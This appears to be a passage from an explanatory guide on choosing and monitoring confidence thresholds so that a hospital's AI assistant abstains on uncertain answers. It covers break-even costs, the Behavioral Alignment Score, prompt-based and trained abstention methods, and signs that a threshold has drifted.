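Suppose a wrong answer does 19 times as much harm as a right answer does good. If abstaining does no harm, answering and abstaining break even when the answer has a 95% chance of being right. If abstaining means sending the question to the pharmacist, and that burden is as large as the benefit of a right answer, the break-even point drops to 90%.

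The break-even point applies to each answer, so a set of answers can meet an error target on average and still include some that fall below the break-even point. Suppose again that ten of the 200 passing answers are wrong, an average error rate of 5%, and that five of those ten are among the 20 least confident answers, so only 75% of those 20 are right. With $b = 1$, $c = 19$ and $a = 0$, showing all 200 is worth 190 − 10 × 19 = 0. Withholding the 20 least confident leaves 175 right answers and five wrong ones, which is worth 175 − 5 × 19 = 80.

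The hospital needs calibrated scores to use the formula directly, because a stated confidence of 95% may mean a 70% chance of being right. It can recalibrate the scores on the comparison set. Or it can add up the value of all outcomes at each candidate threshold and choose the threshold with the highest total. This second method doesn't need probabilities, so it works for any score that ranks answers well.

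### A measure built on the same idea

Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, turn the break-even rule into a measure of stated confidence, the Behavioral Alignment Score. A right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-t/(1-t)$, which makes $t$ the break-even point. The system answers whenever the stated confidence $s$ is at least $t$. Averaging the result over all values of $t$ from 0 to 1 gives a score for each answer:

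$$U(s) = \begin{cases} s & \text{if the answer is right,} \\ s + \ln(1-s) & \text{if it is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

BAS is the mean of $U$ over all questions. A wrong answer at 50% confidence scores −0.19, one at 90% scores −1.40 and one at 99% scores −3.62. Wu and colleagues prove that a model gets the highest expected score by stating its true chance of being right. A wrong answer at 100% would score minus infinity, so the software has to cap confidence just below 100%. The choice of cap matters a lot for models that often state 100%, because raising it from 99% to 99.99% lowers the score of a wrong answer at 100% from −3.62 to −8.21.

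A system that never answers has a BAS of 0. All 12 models that Wu and colleagues tested scored below that on SimpleQA, so acting on their stated confidence was worse on average than always abstaining. On MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, all 12 scored between 0.39 and 0.76.

BAS can differ widely between models that score almost the same on other measures. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral's medium-sized model had nearly the same expected calibration error (68.1% and 68.8%) and area under the risk-coverage curve (0.75 and 0.74). But Llama's BAS was −2.97 and Mistral's was −1.26, because Llama gave more of its wrong answers at close to 100% confidence. Asking Llama for three guesses with probabilities raised its BAS to −0.25. Recalibrating its original confidences on separate questions raised it to 0.02, which is barely better than never answering. Llama got only 19%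 of the questions right, so recalibration mostly reduced the harm from its wrong answers.

For the hospital, BAS has the drawback of giving every break-even point equal weight. Half of the weight falls on values of $t$ below 0.5, where a wrong answer does less harm than a right one does good. Wu and colleagues allow for other weights, and a hospital that knows its break-even point is about 95% should put most of the weight near that value.

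### Letting the model decide

The hospital could also describe the costs in the prompt and let the model decide whether to answer. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tested this with a prompt that asks for a confidence, lists five principles such as truthfulness and humility, and announces payoffs: 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". They compared it with an outside threshold on stated confidence, set to give the same coverage. These are the selective accuracies on PopQA, whose questions often concern obscure facts:

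| Model | Coverage | Outside threshold | I-CALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56% | 67.7% | 64.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 71% | 67.0% | 67.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 45% | 42.9% | 48.5% |

I-CALM was clearly better for the weakest model and somewhat worse for GPT-5 mini. With these payoffs, the break-even point is a 70% chance of being correct. A model that estimated its chances accurately and answered only at or above that point would get at least 70% of its answers right, but none of the three models did.

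The models also responded weakly to the size of the penalty. In a version without the five principles, GPT-5 mini's selective accuracy was 58.2%. When Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100, the break-even point rose to 99.4%, but selective accuracy hardly changed, at 57.5%. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 increased selective accuracy to 71.5%. With that reward the model should always have abstained, since no answer could score more than 1, yet it still gave about two thirds of the right answers it was capable of. A hospital that wrote "a wrong answer is 100 times worse" into its prompt would therefore get little extra caution.

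The answer rate was even harder to control with a plain instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain. Given that instruction, GPT-5 mini answered 29% of the questions, Gemini 70% and Llama 0.2%.

A model can also give useful ratings of itself but fail to act on them. Bhattacharyya and colleagues asked six models to judge their confidence, effort and ability before difficult tasks, and allowed them to decline. This worked fairly well for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, whose accuracy rose from 28.2% when it had to answer everything to 41.5% on the tasks it accepted. Gemini 3.0 Flash's accuracy rose only from 52.4% to 53.2%, because it declined very few of the tasks it was likely to fail. Yet its ratings had become more informative about which tasks it would fail. Software that applied a threshold to those ratings could have used information that the model didn't use in its own decisions.

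Developers can also train a model to abstain. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared one such method, TruthRL, with thresholds applied outside the model, at the same coverage, on three models and three sets of factual questions. The original model would have wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined, and 84.6% of those declined by a threshold on semantic entropy. TruthRL made fewer errors overall because the training had also improved its answers. However, its coverage was hard to adjust, and barely changed even when Zhang and colleagues retrained the model with different rewards for abstaining. An outside threshold can be changed without retraining, so one model can serve uses that need different levels of caution, such as a hospital and a trivia game.

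### Signs that a threshold has stopped working

A provider can replace a model without the hospital noticing any difference in the answers. Zhang and colleagues found that training a model for accuracy often weakened its own confidence signals, so even a better model can make an old threshold worse. Several signs are visible from outside:

- **Coverage shifts.** In the checking set, 67% of questions passed. If the share over the next 1,000 questions differs by more than about six points, chance is an unlikely explanation.
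- **Spot checks find too many errors.** If the true error rate is no higher than the bound of 8.3%, a random 100 displayed answers will contain 15 or more errors only about 2% of the time.
- **The pharmacist keeps confirming withheld answers.** If most of the answers that the software withholds turn out to be right, the confidence scores have drifted downwards or no longer separate right from wrong.
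- **Scores bunch together.** A new version that states 95% for nearly everything leaves the threshold with nothing to separate.
- **Answers change form.** Full sentences in place of single words alter every score that compares wording, even if the content is the same.
- **The questions change.** A new ward, a new drug or a new group of users can bring questions that the graded set did not contain.

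Falling coverage is the easiest of these to notice because nurses will complain about it. Rising coverage is more dangerous because the assistant seems more helpful while it may be passing on more errors. The hospital can detect changes in the model itself by rerunning a fixed set of 100 questions every week and comparing the scores, which needs no new grading. If the scores have changed, the hospital should grade a fresh sample and set the threshold again, because adjusting the old threshold by guesswork would leave it without a valid bound.
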